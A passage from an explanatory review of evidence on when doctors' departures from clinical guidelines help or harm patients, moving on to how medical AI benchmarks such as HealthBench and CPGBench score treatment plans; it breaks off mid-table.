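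Other explanations are plausible, given the paper's own figures. An all-or-nothing score treats missing one treatment the same as missing four. Between the two periods, adherence to the recommendations rose from 75% to 93% for chemotherapy and from 70% to 84% for hormone therapy, so many women in the later "off guideline" group probably received more of the recommended care than those in the earlier group. Their tumours may also have been less dangerous. The most aggressive grade made up 45% of tumours in the first period and 15% in the second, and the survival model did not adjust for grade.

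A larger study supports these more mundane explanations. Wolters, Wischhusen and colleagues (2015), in *Guidelines are advantageous, though not essential for improved survival*, followed 9,061 German patients treated between 1991 and 2009. Survival also improved among their patients treated off guideline. They attributed this mainly to lower-risk patients and medical advances, and found that off-guideline patients increasingly received the recommended drugs. Women whose treatment followed the guideline completely still did better.

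The paradox also depends on which women are counted. When Jacke and colleagues looked only at women who lived in the district, the improvement among off-guideline patients shrank to about three percentage points and was no longer significant. In the later period, 91% of the women in the district whose treatment followed the guidelines survived, against 84% of the others. That gap was not significant either, but with 266 women the study could easily have missed a real difference. The study is therefore weak evidence that departing from guidelines is harmless, and even weaker evidence that it helps.

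### Patients with several diseases

The case for departing from guidelines is strongest for people with multimorbidity, meaning two or more long-term conditions, because most guidelines cover one disease at a time. In *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases* (2005), Cynthia Boyd and colleagues showed what happens when a doctor follows every relevant guideline for a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure, osteoporosis, osteoarthritis and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition. Each condition was moderately severe, and none is unusual at her age.

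They then combined the guidelines' recommendations for the five diseases. The woman would take 12 different drugs in 19 doses a day, at five set times, at a cost of $406 a month. She would also have many other tasks, such as exercising, checking her feet and following several diets at once. Some recommendations work against each other. For instance, an anti-inflammatory drug for her arthritis can raise the blood pressure that other drugs are supposed to lower.

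The recommendations in this plan become a problem only in combination, and none of the guideline panels had to consider them together. Most of the guidelines that Boyd and colleagues examined did not discuss older patients with several illnesses or explain how to account for patients' preferences. A sensible doctor might ask the woman what bothers her most and drop three of the drugs. Her adherence would then fall to 75%, and she would count as a failure on an all-or-nothing score. Boyd and colleagues warned that paying doctors for adherence could reward the wrong care for patients like her.

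Mary Tinetti and colleagues had made the general argument a year earlier, in *Potential Pitfalls of Disease-Specific Guidelines for Patients with Multiple Conditions* (2004). The trials behind a guideline often exclude people with several illnesses, so they don't show what a drug does for someone who already takes eight others. Side effects become more likely with each added drug, and the benefit may shrink if something else is likely to kill the patient first. Patients also have different goals, so Tinetti and colleagues concluded that doctors should start from those instead of treating each disease to its own standard.

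British general practitioners made similar complaints at a conference session that Papanikitas and Lunan (2018) describe in *Inside general practice ethics*. Some of the roughly 50 delegates thought that following single-disease guidelines could harm frail older people. They suggested that doctors have a duty to override a clearly inappropriate guideline, although the trainees among them worried about being blamed for doing so.

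Later work has measured the conflicts between guidelines. *Drug-disease and drug-drug interactions* (Dumbreck and colleagues, 2015) examined 12 British national guidelines and found 133 potentially serious interactions between drugs recommended in the type 2 diabetes guideline and drugs recommended in the others. The guidelines mentioned few of them. The study found far fewer cases in which another disease made a recommended diabetes drug risky, and most of those involved chronic kidney disease. A panel could write an exception for kidney disease into the diabetes guideline, which would leave the doctor less to work out alone.

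*Association between guideline recommended drugs and death in older adults with multiple chronic conditions* (2015), by Tinetti and colleagues, is a study of 8,578 older Americans. For most of the heart and blood pressure drugs, people who took them survived longer, by about as much as the original trials would predict. For several other drugs, including metformin for diabetes, there was no such link. Confounding by indication affects this study as well, and it measured survival, not whether people felt better. But it suggests that having many illnesses is not by itself a reason to withhold a drug. Exceptions are more common in patients with several diseases, but the doctor still has to identify which drug a particular patient can do without.

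### Judging exceptions one at a time

Survival studies treat all deviations alike. A more direct approach is to judge whether the reason for each one was good, as Stephen Persell and colleagues did in *Frequency of Inappropriate Medical Exceptions to Quality Measures* (2010). At a large American internal medicine practice, software reminded doctors of 16 quality measures for chronic disease and prevention, and let them record a medical reason for not following one. A panel of fellow doctors then reviewed the reasons.

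In seven months, doctors recorded 650 exceptions. In 36 cases they had used the tool without giving any medical reason. Of the other 614, the panel judged 93.6% appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain. Inappropriate exceptions were most common in diabetes, at 10.8%. After the panel told the doctors about the 19 inappropriate exceptions, they changed the treatment in eight of those cases.

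When the stakes are equal, departures help on balance if more than half are justified, and these doctors were far above that threshold. Even counting the 36 empty entries and the uncertain cases as failures, 88% of the exceptions were appropriate. But the doctors had to write down a reason and knew that colleagues would read it. The review didn't cover patients whose treatment a doctor forgot, because nobody records an exception for those. It also couldn't find patients who received the standard treatment when they should have been exceptions. The result shows that doctors are usually right when they state a medical reason for deviating, but it doesn't extend to deviations in general.

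Studies of drug alerts give a less favourable picture. Many hospitals and clinics use decision-support software that warns doctors when they are about to prescribe something risky, and doctors can override the warning. The older systems apply fixed rules, such as warning when a patient has a recorded allergy to the drug, unlike the language-model alerts that researchers have since tried in Kenya. Karen Nanji and colleagues analysed 157,483 of these rule-based alerts in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Doctors overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged about 53% appropriate.

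That average combines very different results for different types of alert. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about poor kidney function, but 92% of the allergy overrides were appropriate, compared with 12% of the kidney overrides. Using the override rate to measure either careless prescribing or good judgment would have missed this difference.

The likely reason is that the rules differ in quality. Allergy records include many old or minor reactions, and a doctor can get information the software lacks by asking whether the patient has taken the drug safely since. A kidney alert usually applies a dosing rule to a blood test result, and a doctor seldom has better information. This fits the earlier research on formulas and experts.

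Nanji and colleagues found the same pattern among hospital patients in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2018). Doctors overrode 73% of the alerts. About 60% of the overrides were appropriate, including 96.5% of those for allergy alerts but only 2.2% of those for kidney alerts.

Reviewers' verdicts on overrides are opinions, and reviewers might mark down any decision that looks unconventional. Adrian Wong and colleagues compared such verdicts with patient outcomes in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (2018). They judged 81.6% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. There were 2.7 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 per 100 inappropriate ones. Identifying potential injuries also takes some judgment, but the sixfold difference suggests that reviewers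 can tell good departures from bad ones reasonably well.

### Whether departures go to the patients who gain

Reading records is slow, and it depends on what doctors choose to write down. Economists have tried another test that doesn't require doctors to state their reasons. Suppose a guideline recommends a drug for a group of patients, and doctors withhold it from some of them. If the doctors know something useful, the patients who go without should be those who would have gained least. But if those patients would have gained as much as the treated ones, the departures were not serving them.

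Jason Abaluck and colleagues applied this test to atrial fibrillation in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (2020). Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart, which can travel to the brain and cause a stroke. Blood thinners prevent many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding. American guidelines recommended them for patients who scored two or more on CHADS2, which gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke.

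Abaluck and colleagues combined treatment records from the US Veterans Health Administration with data from eight randomised trials. The trials let them estimate how much different kinds of patient benefit from the drugs, without the confounding that affects registry studies. Doctors often departed from the guideline, and the measured differences in benefit did not justify these departures. After first mentioning the score in their notes, doctors followed the guideline somewhat more closely but still often departed from it. The researchers concluded that stricter adherence would prevent many more strokes than making more doctors aware of the guideline.

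This is probably the strongest evidence that ordinary deviation from guidelines can harm patients, because it estimates the benefit of treatment from trials. Its main weakness is that a doctor may know things it doesn't measure, such as that a patient drinks heavily, keeps missing blood tests or has refused the drug. The trial data cannot show how such facts change the balance of benefit and harm, so some departures that look unjustified could be broken-leg cases. But these cases would have to be very common to account for the overall pattern, and an earlier study of the same drugs suggests a different explanation.

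In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (2006), Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues studied Canadian doctors who had a patient suffer a serious bleed while taking warfarin, a blood thinner. Over the next 90 days, the odds that these doctors prescribed warfarin to their other patients with atrial fibrillation were 21% lower than before, although one patient's bleed is almost no evidence of another patient's risk. When a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke, the doctors did not prescribe it more often afterwards. These doctors were relying on their own experience, the reason that Kolkhir and colleagues heard most often, and it shifted their prescribing only away from warfarin, whatever the next patient needed.

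Depression is different because several antidepressants work about equally well on average, but patients respond differently, and a doctor often has to try more than one. Guidelines therefore leave much of the choice to the doctor. Using insurance claims, Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod found in *Understanding Doctor Decision Making* (2020) that, among skilled doctors, those who used a wider range of drugs had better patient outcomes. But choices that violated even the loose professional guidelines were associated with worse outcomes.

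Currie and MacLeod explain this with a model of how doctors learn. A doctor starts with a belief about which drug is best on average, tries one, and sees how the patient responds. A doctor with good diagnostic skill reads the response accurately, so trying a less common drug provides useful information and leads to a better match between drug and patient. A doctor with poor diagnostic skill misreads the response and does better by staying with the usual choice. In simulations of the model, giving doctors more drugs to choose from could make them perform worse.

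As with the registry studies, the link between violations and poor outcomes may partly reflect how ill the patients were, because doctors who treat unusual patients may both use unusual drugs and see worse results. But the study distinguishes tailoring treatment from violating guidelines, which adherence research usually conflates. The skilled doctors tailored treatment by choosing well among the drugs that the guidelines allowed, and they would have received the same adherence score as a doctor who prescribed one drug to everybody.

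## Experiments on how doctors follow protocols and tailor care

Researchers have used two kinds of experiment to avoid the confounding in observational studies. In some, they randomly assign patients to be treated by a protocol (a guideline written as step-by-step instructions) or by their doctors' own judgment. In others, actors present the same scripted illness to many doctors, so differences in treatment come from the doctors.

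### Three trials of a sepsis protocol

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. In septic shock, its most dangerous form, blood pressure falls and the organs get too little oxygen. In 2001, Emanuel Rivers and colleagues tested a protocol called early goal-directed therapy in one American emergency department. *Evolution of Sepsis Management in the Emergency Department* (Mansoor, Ghassan and colleagues, 2026) describes the protocol. Over six hours, staff gave fluids and drugs to bring the patient's blood pressure and the pressure in a large vein near the heart to set targets. They also measured the oxygen left in the blood returning to the heart. If it was below 70% of the maximum, they transfused red blood cells, and if that failed, gave dobutamine, a drug that makes the heart pump harder. Among the trial's 263 patients, 30% of those on the protocol died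 in hospital, compared with 46.5% of those on standard care.

International guidelines adopted the protocol's targets, but many hospitals did not. Doctors doubted that a result from one hospital would hold elsewhere, and the protocol was complicated and needed extra staff and equipment. Three larger trials then tested the protocol again: ProCESS in the United States, ARISE mainly in Australia and New Zealand, and ProMISe in England. All three compared it with usual care, meaning whatever treatment the doctors chose. ProCESS also had a third group, whose doctors followed a simpler protocol that didn't require a catheter in a central vein.

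| Trial | Patients | Died, full protocol | Died, simpler protocol | Died, usual care | Deaths counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCESS | 1,341 | 21.0% | 18.2% | 18.9% | In hospital, up to 60 days |
| ARISE | 1,600 | 18.6% | not tested | 18.8% | Up to 90 days |
| ProMISe | 1,260 | 29.5% | not tested | 29.2% | Up to 90 days |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The three teams had planned from the start to pool their results. Among the 3,723 patients in the pooled analysis, 24.9% died within 90 days on the full protocol and 25.4% on usual care. That result is compatible with the protocol lowering the odds of death by up to 18% or raising them by up to 14%, but not with a benefit close to the one seen in 2001.

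Patients on the protocol got more treatment. In the English trial, 18.1% of them received dobutamine in the first six hours, compared with 3.8% of patients on usual care (Mouncey, Osborn and colleagues, 2015, *Trial of early, goal-directed resuscitation for septic shock*). Protocol patients were also more than twice as likely to get a red-cell transfusion, and they stayed longer in intensive care.

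By the time of these trials, usual care already achieved much of what the protocol was meant to do, so the results don't by themselves show that doctors' judgment is as good as a protocol. Every patient in the English trial received antibiotics before being assigned to a group, and the typical patient had already had about two litres of fluid. In the usual-care group, 24.6% died before leaving hospital, compared with 30% in Rivers's protocol group, although the English patients also seem to have been less ill. In *Recognizing and managing sepsis*, members of the ProCESS team also thought that the exact way of giving fluids and drugs made no difference as long as doctors gave them early and aggressively, along with early antibiotics.

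The trials therefore compared the protocol with doctors who had already adopted its most useful parts. The results suggest that the remaining parts, such as the oxygen target and the extra transfusions, add little or nothing on average. They don't show how doctors would have done if nobody had written a sepsis protocol.

The trials also could not test doctors' judgment about the clearest exceptions, because those patients never entered. Of the 6,192 patients in England who met the basic entry criteria, the trial excluded 841 because the treating doctor thought aggressive care unsuitable, and clinicians kept out another 449 who were otherwise eligible. Some of these patients were probably the broken-leg cases for whom the protocol would have been wrong. The result applies to the remaining patients, for whom doctors had no strong objection to either approach.

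The protocol adjusted treatment to each patient's measurements, hour by hour, so this was not a comparison of uniform care with tailored care. It was the kind of detailed rule Meehl would have approved of. The usual-care doctors could take account of anything they noticed, but this did not detectably improve survival either.

When the guidelines still recommended the protocol's targets, doctors giving usual care would have scored worse in an audit, even though their patients survived just as often. The guidelines have since changed. According to Mansoor and colleagues, the 2026 international guidelines recommend giving antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour, for septic shock or probable sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, doctors can take up to three hours to investigate first. The panel left more room for judgment where delay is less dangerous.

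### What prompts do to care

Guidelines often reach doctors as on-screen prompts and rarely come with a trained team and a six-hour schedule. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 trials of such prompts, most of them randomised, covering about 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians.

On average, prompts raised the share of patients who got the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. In the typical control group, 39.4% of patients got that care, so a typical prompt would raise the figure to about 45%. The gain was 10 points or more in a quarter of the trials, and 62 points in one. Gains were larger in children's medicine and where adherence started low, but these factors explained little of the variation between trials.

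The effect on patients was much smaller. Thirty trials measured clinical results such as death, bleeding or reaching a blood pressure target, and the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. In a quarter of those results, patients whose doctors got prompts did at least 0.7 points worse.

The prompts may have recommended the right care despite this gap, because adherence can rise by several points with almost no measurable change in patients' health, at least over the length of a trial. Suppose a drug brings one extra patient in ten to the blood pressure target. If prompts lead doctors to prescribe it to 5.8 more patients in every 100, only about 0.6 more will reach the target, even if every prescription is right. Some benefits, such as those of vaccination or cancer screening, also take years to appear.

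Like other adherence figures, these don't show how many patients who missed the recommended care were justified exceptions. Prompts that made doctors record a reason for not complying raised adherence by 4.8 points more than other prompts, though the true difference could be close to zero. The trials don't show whether having to give a reason stopped careless departures, as Meehl would have hoped, or made justified ones too much trouble on a busy day.

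Kwan and colleagues expected the same limit to apply to AI. A tool that works by alerting doctors can help only as much as they respond to it, however accurate its algorithm is.

### Errors that don't show in the record

Weiner (2021), in *Contextualizing care*, describes a patient, "Ms. Davis", whose HbA1c has risen to 9.0%. Her doctor increases her insulin, refers her for dietary advice and orders the usual tests. An auditor who happens to pick her record finds that her care met the standard. At her next visit the result is even higher, and a different doctor asks why she is having trouble. Her partner of 30 years has had a stroke, and she is depressed and so busy caring for him that she often misses her medicines. The new plan includes respite care and treatment for depression, and her diabetes starts to improve.

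The first plan was a contextual error. It fitted the evidence on high blood sugar, but it was unlikely to work because the insulin dose had never been the problem. Saul Weiner, the American physician who has led most of the research on such errors, lists 12 areas of life that may cause the problem, including money, social support, competing responsibilities and emotional state.

A review of medical records can't reliably find contextual errors, because a doctor who never asks about a patient's life has nothing to write down. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care*, compared doctors' notes with secret recordings of their visits and found that the notes also sometimes listed tasks the doctor had not done. To measure contextual errors, researchers needed to observe the visit and know in advance what the patient would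 reveal if asked.

### Sending actors to the doctor

Unannounced standardized patients are actors who visit doctors while posing as real patients and follow a fixed script. Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver (2010), in *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care*, sent them to 111 internal medicine doctors at 14 American practices between 2007 and 2009. The team wrote four scenarios, each in several variants. A visit went like this:

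1. The actor described a medical problem and dropped two hints, called red flags. One suggested a medical complication (a biomedical red flag), and the other suggested a difficulty in the patient's life (a contextual red flag).
2. The doctor either asked about a hint, which the researchers called probing, or let it pass.
3. If the doctor asked, the actor gave the answer for that variant. It revealed either a real complication or nothing that mattered.
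4. The researchers checked whether the doctor's plan was free of errors for that variant.

Both hints came up in every visit, so a doctor could not tell the variants apart without asking. In one variant both hints were harmless and the standard plan was right, so a doctor who assumed that every hint was serious would have got that variant wrong. The study could therefore detect both missed exceptions and needless departures from the standard plan.

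In one of the team's scripts, a man with uncontrolled asthma remarks during the visit, "Boy, it's been tough since I lost my job." The complication is that he has also lost his health insurance. The table shows how the four variants of such a case would work. The medical hint (a cough that comes on after meals) and the harmless answers are invented for illustration, but the percentages are the real results across all four scenarios.

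| Variant | What the doctor learns by asking | Right plan | Error-free plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complication | He is insured through his wife, and the cough was a brief cold | Step up the asthma treatment | 73% |
| Biomedical | Stomach acid is irritating his airways | Treat the acid reflux | 38% |
| Contextual | He has no insurance and can't afford his inhaler | Switch to a cheaper generic drug | 22% |
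| Both | Both of the above | Treat the reflux and switch to a generic | 9% |

In the real asthma visits, doctors who overlooked the lost job often ordered more drugs, lung function tests or a referral to a specialist. More drugs are unlikely to help a man who can't pay for the inhaler he has already been prescribed. In a study of 400 visits by actors, Schwartz and colleagues report that the unnecessary tests and treatments that followed such oversights cost a median of $231 per visit.

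Doctors asked about 63% of the biomedical hints and 51% of the contextual ones, but failure to ask only partly explains the flawed plans. If they asked roughly as often in the contextual variant as in the others, more than half of those who learned about the problem still made a flawed plan. Some of those flaws were unrelated to context, since 27% of plans contained an error even when there was no complication.

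The figures don't measure how often doctors make contextual errors in practice, because the researchers planted an opportunity for error in every visit. They used only four scenarios, and the doctors were meeting the "patient" for the first time, whereas a family doctor may already know that a patient has lost his job. In *Contextualizing Care*, a post for the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, Weiner estimates that contextual errors occur in about 15% of real visits and that doctors fail to address contextual factors about half the time.

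### Whether tailoring helps patients

To find out whether patients do better when doctors tailor care, Weiner's team asked real patients to carry audio recorders into their appointments. Trained coders listened to each recording and read the medical record. They noted each contextual red flag, whether the doctor asked about it, what the patient revealed and whether the plan accounted for it.

The red flag also determined what counted as a good outcome, such as a fall in HbA1c if it had been rising, or fewer missed appointments if the patient had been missing them. The assistant who looked up the outcome did not know how the coders had rated the plan.

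In the first such study, of 601 visits, doctors tailored care 59% of the time, and patients had significantly better outcomes when doctors did so. That rate is much higher than the 22% in the actor study, probably in part because real patients often mention a problem without being asked, while the actors waited for the question. In a second study, of 4,496 visits at six US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics, there was one additional good outcome for every six plans that took account of the patient's circumstances.

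That is a large effect, but patients were not randomly assigned to get a tailored plan. Some problems are easier to solve than others. A doctor can give a pill box to a patient who loses track of his tablets, but can do less for one who has nowhere to live. The first patient is more likely to get a plan that coders rate as tailored, and more likely to improve. Tailoring probably helps, since a treatment that the patient can't afford or manage won't work, but the true benefit may well be smaller than one in six.

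### Teaching doctors to tailor

Training doctors to tailor care improved their performance when they knew they were being assessed, but not in their everyday work. In a randomised trial that Weiner describes, medical students taught to look for contextual problems did better with actors playing patients in a simulation laboratory than untrained students did. A later study found the same for junior doctors. But when real patients secretly recorded visits with those junior doctors, the trained ones did no better than the untrained.

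Showing doctors how they perform in practice seems to do more. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) studied a programme that regularly showed clinicians examples of their own team's successes and contextual errors. Clinics joined at different times, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Patients' outcomes improved, and hospital admissions fell by 2.5% relative to the comparison group, saving an estimated $25 million, or nearly $75 for each dollar spent. Many things affect hospital admissions, so the savings are less certain than the finding that doctors changed their behaviour. In one group of doctors, the share of contextual factors addressed in care plans rose from 54% to 88%, though in most places it levels off at 70% to 80%.

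Feedback may not improve every kind of care equally. Schwartz and colleagues sent actors on 217 visits to 59 clinicians in New Jersey, and gave the clinicians feedback halfway through. The clinicians did 46% of the expected tasks before the feedback and 56% after. Nearly all the improvement was in tasks that are much the same for every patient. The rate of proper advice on stopping smoking rose from 24% to 58%, and the rate of recognizing depression rose from 52% to 70%. But clinicians were no better at finding out why a patient with diabetes wasn't taking the medicine (59% before, 60% after) or at noticing that a patient was reluctant to have cancer screening (39% before, 34% after). The study had no control group for these measures, and the individual results are imprecise. Still, it gives reason to suspect that a checklist score can rise without any improvement in tailoring.

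### What counts as a fair human baseline

Doctors in the 2010 study made an error-free plan for 22% of patients with a contextual complication. An AI system that did so for 40% could therefore be an improvement, even though 40% seems low. To find out, researchers have to measure how well doctors tailor care in the same cases instead of assuming that they do it well.

Doctors and AI systems also have to be tested under the same conditions. In the actor study, doctors had to notice a passing remark and ask about it. An AI system given a written vignette that states that the patient has lost his insurance does not have to do either, so a higher score on the vignette would not show that the system is better than the doctors. A fair comparison would give the doctors the same complete vignette or make the system ask its own questions, as some researchers have proposed doing with the actors' scripts.

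A baseline can also be too high, because doctors taking a written test know they are being assessed. The trial of junior doctors suggests that they will tailor care more on such a test than they do at work, so a system that scores below them might still do better than their ordinary practice. A suitable baseline also depends on which doctors are tested. When actors posing as patients with diabetes made 97 visits to clinics in rural China, *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases* found that clinicians completed 17% of the recommended questions and examinations, and that about a third of the treatments were correct. American internists from 2007 to 2009 are a poor baseline for those clinics, and perhaps for American clinics today.

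Finally, the result depends on the mix of cases. Weiner's estimates for real visits imply that roughly 30% involve a contextual factor. Suppose a test has the same proportion, and the other 70% of its cases have no complication. A system that asked no questions and always gave the correct standard plan would score 70%, with every contextual case wrong. Doctors who performed as they did in the actor study would be right in 73% of the standard cases and 22% of the contextual ones, for a total of about 58%, 12 points below the system.

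## How medical AI benchmarks are scored and what the scoring rewards

Whoever writes a benchmark decides which facts about a patient earn points, how much a mistake lowers the score, and whether recommending too much also lowers it. These choices can determine which of two treatment plans scores higher. Recent tests of free-text medical advice mostly judge answers against guidelines or doctor-written rubrics.

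### How HealthBench adds up points

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known rubric benchmark. Language models generated most of its 5,000 conversations about health. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a larger suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, 262 doctors from 60 countries then wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. In one example from *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), an emergency doctor asks what has changed in the cardiac arrest guidelines, and the rubric has ten criteria.

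A criterion carries positive points if a good reply should meet it, and negative points if a good reply should avoid it. An automated grader, GPT-4.1 in the original version, marks each criterion as met or not met. The score is

*score* = (points gained − points lost) ÷ (total positive points available)

*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents summarise medical research, follows this formula and counts any negative total as zero. A score can depend heavily on the point values the writer picks. For example, a reply gains five points for getting both the direction and the size of a treatment's effect right, and loses six for one invented citation.

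Under this formula, a reply can make up for one serious omission by including several minor items. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which tests models on Chinese clinical cases, calls this compensatory scoring and instead sets a threshold for how much of the rubric a reply must cover. Auditors of diabetes care must similarly choose whether to average across the items of recommended care or require all of them.

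### What a needless test costs

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. Plan A meets nine of them but orders six tests the patient doesn't need. Plan B meets six and orders no unnecessary tests. Which plan scores higher depends on how many points the rubric deducts for each unnecessary test.

| Cost of each needless test | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 60% |
| Half a point | 60% | 60% |
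| One point | 30% | 60% |

With no penalty for needless tests, plan A scores 9 points and plan B scores 6. The plans tie if the penalty is half a point per needless test, and plan B scores higher if the penalty is larger.

A rubric can deduct points for a test only if someone wrote a criterion about it. Doctors can list most of what a good plan contains but can't foresee everything a model might order without reason. If they foresee two of the six unnecessary tests and deduct a point for each, plan A still scores higher, 7 to 6.

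Doctors tend to answer such questions briefly. In *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, the experts' reference answers averaged 94 words, compared with 200 to 500 for typical model replies. A short answer can contain what the patient most needs, but it has fewer chances to meet a criterion. Bedi and colleagues observed that HealthBench rewards exhaustive replies, and this is probably one reason.

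The same arithmetic affects how much a score rewards tailoring a plan to the patient. Suppose the rubric for the man with asthma who has lost his job and insurance has ten one-point criteria, one of which is noticing that he can't afford his inhaler. A plan that meets the other nine scores 90%, although he won't be able to buy what it prescribes. A plan that switches him to a cheap generic and meets five of the other criteria scores 60%. If noticing that he can't afford the inhaler is worth ten points instead of one, the first plan gets 9 points out of 19, or 47%, and the second gets 15, or 79%.

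The method doesn't determine which weight is right. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because doctors set its weights by hand, without explaining why one item matters more than another or formally linking the weights to the strength of the medical evidence. GAPS generates its rubrics automatically from guidelines. This makes the scoring more consistent, but an answer can earn credit for tailoring only to exceptions that a guideline mentions. Few guidelines mention job loss, so an answer that takes it into account would rarely earn credit for doing so.

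### Credit for context

HealthBench rewards some individualized judgment, with criteria for asking about missing information and for hedging when the facts are uncertain. The 2025 survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* noted that models at the time did not reliably seek context.

*Health-SCORE* (2026) uses a shorter list of criteria that graders can apply to many different questions. One criterion is that a reply asks for missing information or explains how the advice depends on it. Another is that the reply follows the latest clinical guidelines. A good reply can usually meet both. But a reply about the 79-year-old woman with diabetes who has fallen twice could meet the first criterion and not the second if it asks about falls and then leaves her treatment unchanged.

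Giving a model credit for asking questions also doesn't measure whether it uses the answers. Many doctors in Weiner's actor study probably learned why the patient was struggling and still made a flawed plan. A model could earn the points by ending every reply with the same list of questions.

A successor, HealthBench Professional (2026), has 525 conversations started by medical professionals and 1,135 scoring criteria. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), who argue in *Position* that researchers should judge medical AI by what happens to real patients, checked these criteria against guidelines and similar documents. They set aside 150 as non-clinical, including criteria about formatting and seeking context. Using a language model and checking its work by hand, they traced 881 of the other 985 to a passage in such a document. Allowing for errors, they estimated the share at about 86%. Only 28 criteria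 contradicted a guideline, so a model seldom has to depart from one to get full marks.

Kaul and Khurshid contrast the 86% with studies of medical practice, in which only about 55% to 60% of care matches guidelines. They suspect that doctors writing grading criteria defer to official documents instead of drawing on their full experience. But the two figures measure different things, and the gap may have a less worrying cause, since doctors at work forget things and run out of time, while a doctor writing a criterion can look up the answer. A criterion that matches a guideline can also still require tailoring care to the patient, if the guideline lists the exception.

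### Agreement as a stand-in for truth

The HealthBench team checked GPT-4.1 as a grader by comparing its marks with clinicians' marks, and concluded that it agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Kaul and Khurshid point out that 91% of the clinicians' marks were on items that exactly two clinicians had judged. The table shows the 5,105 items on whether a reply was free of factual errors.

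| GPT-4.1's mark | Both clinicians said accurate | Clinicians disagreed | Both clinicians said inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| Inaccurate | 221 | 208 | 205 |

The two clinicians disagreed in about a quarter of cases. GPT-4.1 accepted 246 of the 451 replies that both clinicians rejected. An overall agreement rate hides this weakness because most of the replies were acceptable.

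Kaul and Khurshid calculate that even if all three graders are right whenever they agree, GPT-4.1 could be right anywhere from 66% to 100% of the time, depending on who is right in the remaining cases. Neither extreme is likely, but the counts alone can't rule them out. Deciding whether a plan suits a patient takes more judgment than deciding whether a statement is true, so two clinicians would probably disagree about it at least as often.

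Evaluations of earlier clinical AI had the same problem. In the 2010s, researchers often judged IBM's Watson for Oncology by whether the cancer treatments it recommended matched those chosen by a hospital's tumour board, a panel of cancer specialists. High agreement showed that the software could reproduce the panel's choices, but not that patients did well on those treatments.

### Whether models can apply a guideline

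Tests built from guidelines don't need doctors to write each answer, so they can be much larger. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduced CPGBench, which uses 32,155 recommendations extracted from 3,418 guidelines. The guidelines come from nine countries and regions and two international organisations. For each recommendation, a language model wrote a conversation that applies it properly. In the detection task, the tested model reads the conversation and tries to identify the recommendation. In the adherence task, the researchers remove the reply that applies the recommendation, and the tested model has to write its own.

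The eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, detected 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations but adhered to only 21.8% to 63.2%. GPT-5 had the highest adherence. Llama 3 8B, a small model, had the lowest, even though it detected 79.4% of the recommendations. The gap may exist partly because recognising advice on the page is easier than producing it unprompted. Current models would probably do better.

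These models often failed to give the standard advice at all, which counts against the idea that AI's main fault is following guidelines too closely. Fifty-six clinicians checked samples of the material and judged over 99% of the conversations suitable, so bad test items don't explain the low scores. Some of the failures may have been reasonable, because the overall rate covers recommendations of every strength, including conditional ones.

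CPGBench builds every patient to fit the recommendation, so it measures something close to the false-departure rate. It can't measure the hit rate for exceptions, because it has no cases where a model should depart from the guideline.

### How Google and BMJ turn guidance into test cases

A benchmark that Google researchers published in November 2026 goes further in representing differences between patients. Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, describe how they built it from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that doctors consult while seeing patients. They used 436 of its articles, each on one condition, 354 in a US edition and 82 in an international one. For treatment, the process works like this:

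1. A Gemini model converts the article's treatment section into a branching tree. Each branch depends on a fact about the patient, such as the severity of the illness, another disease, or an earlier drug that failed.
2. Automated checks compare the tree with the article and flag any drug, dose or test that the article doesn't mention, even if it is medically correct.
3. The model writes two to four patients for each path through the tree, including atypical and borderline ones.
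4. A second set of checks confirms that the patient's details lead to that path and no other. If a detail would lead a doctor elsewhere or make the planned treatment unsafe, the model rewrites the case.

In the tree for atrial fibrillation, for example, an unstable patient gets an electric shock to restore the heart's rhythm, while a stable outpatient gets drugs to slow the heart and prevent clots. A model that gave every patient with atrial fibrillation the same treatment would score badly. The benchmark tests whether models tailor care to the medical facts that a guideline covers, which is a large part of tailoring care.

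The last step, however, removes the cases that would test more than guideline-following. If the diabetes article has a branch for patients who have fallen because of low blood sugar, the 79-year-old woman can appear in the test, and the guideline answer is to leave her treatment alone. If it has no such branch, the checks should remove her falls from the case, because they make the planned treatment unsafe. No patient in the test should therefore need care that the article doesn't describe.

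The full set has 4,561 cases. The core benchmark has 3,200, divided equally among diagnosis, tests, treatment and complications. Another 630 cover US guidance that changed recently, and 731 have different correct answers under the US and international editions.

### What the four-point scale accepts

A Gemini model grades each plan on a four-point scale.

| Score | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Adherent or acceptable | The recommended drug, or an equivalent one from the same class |
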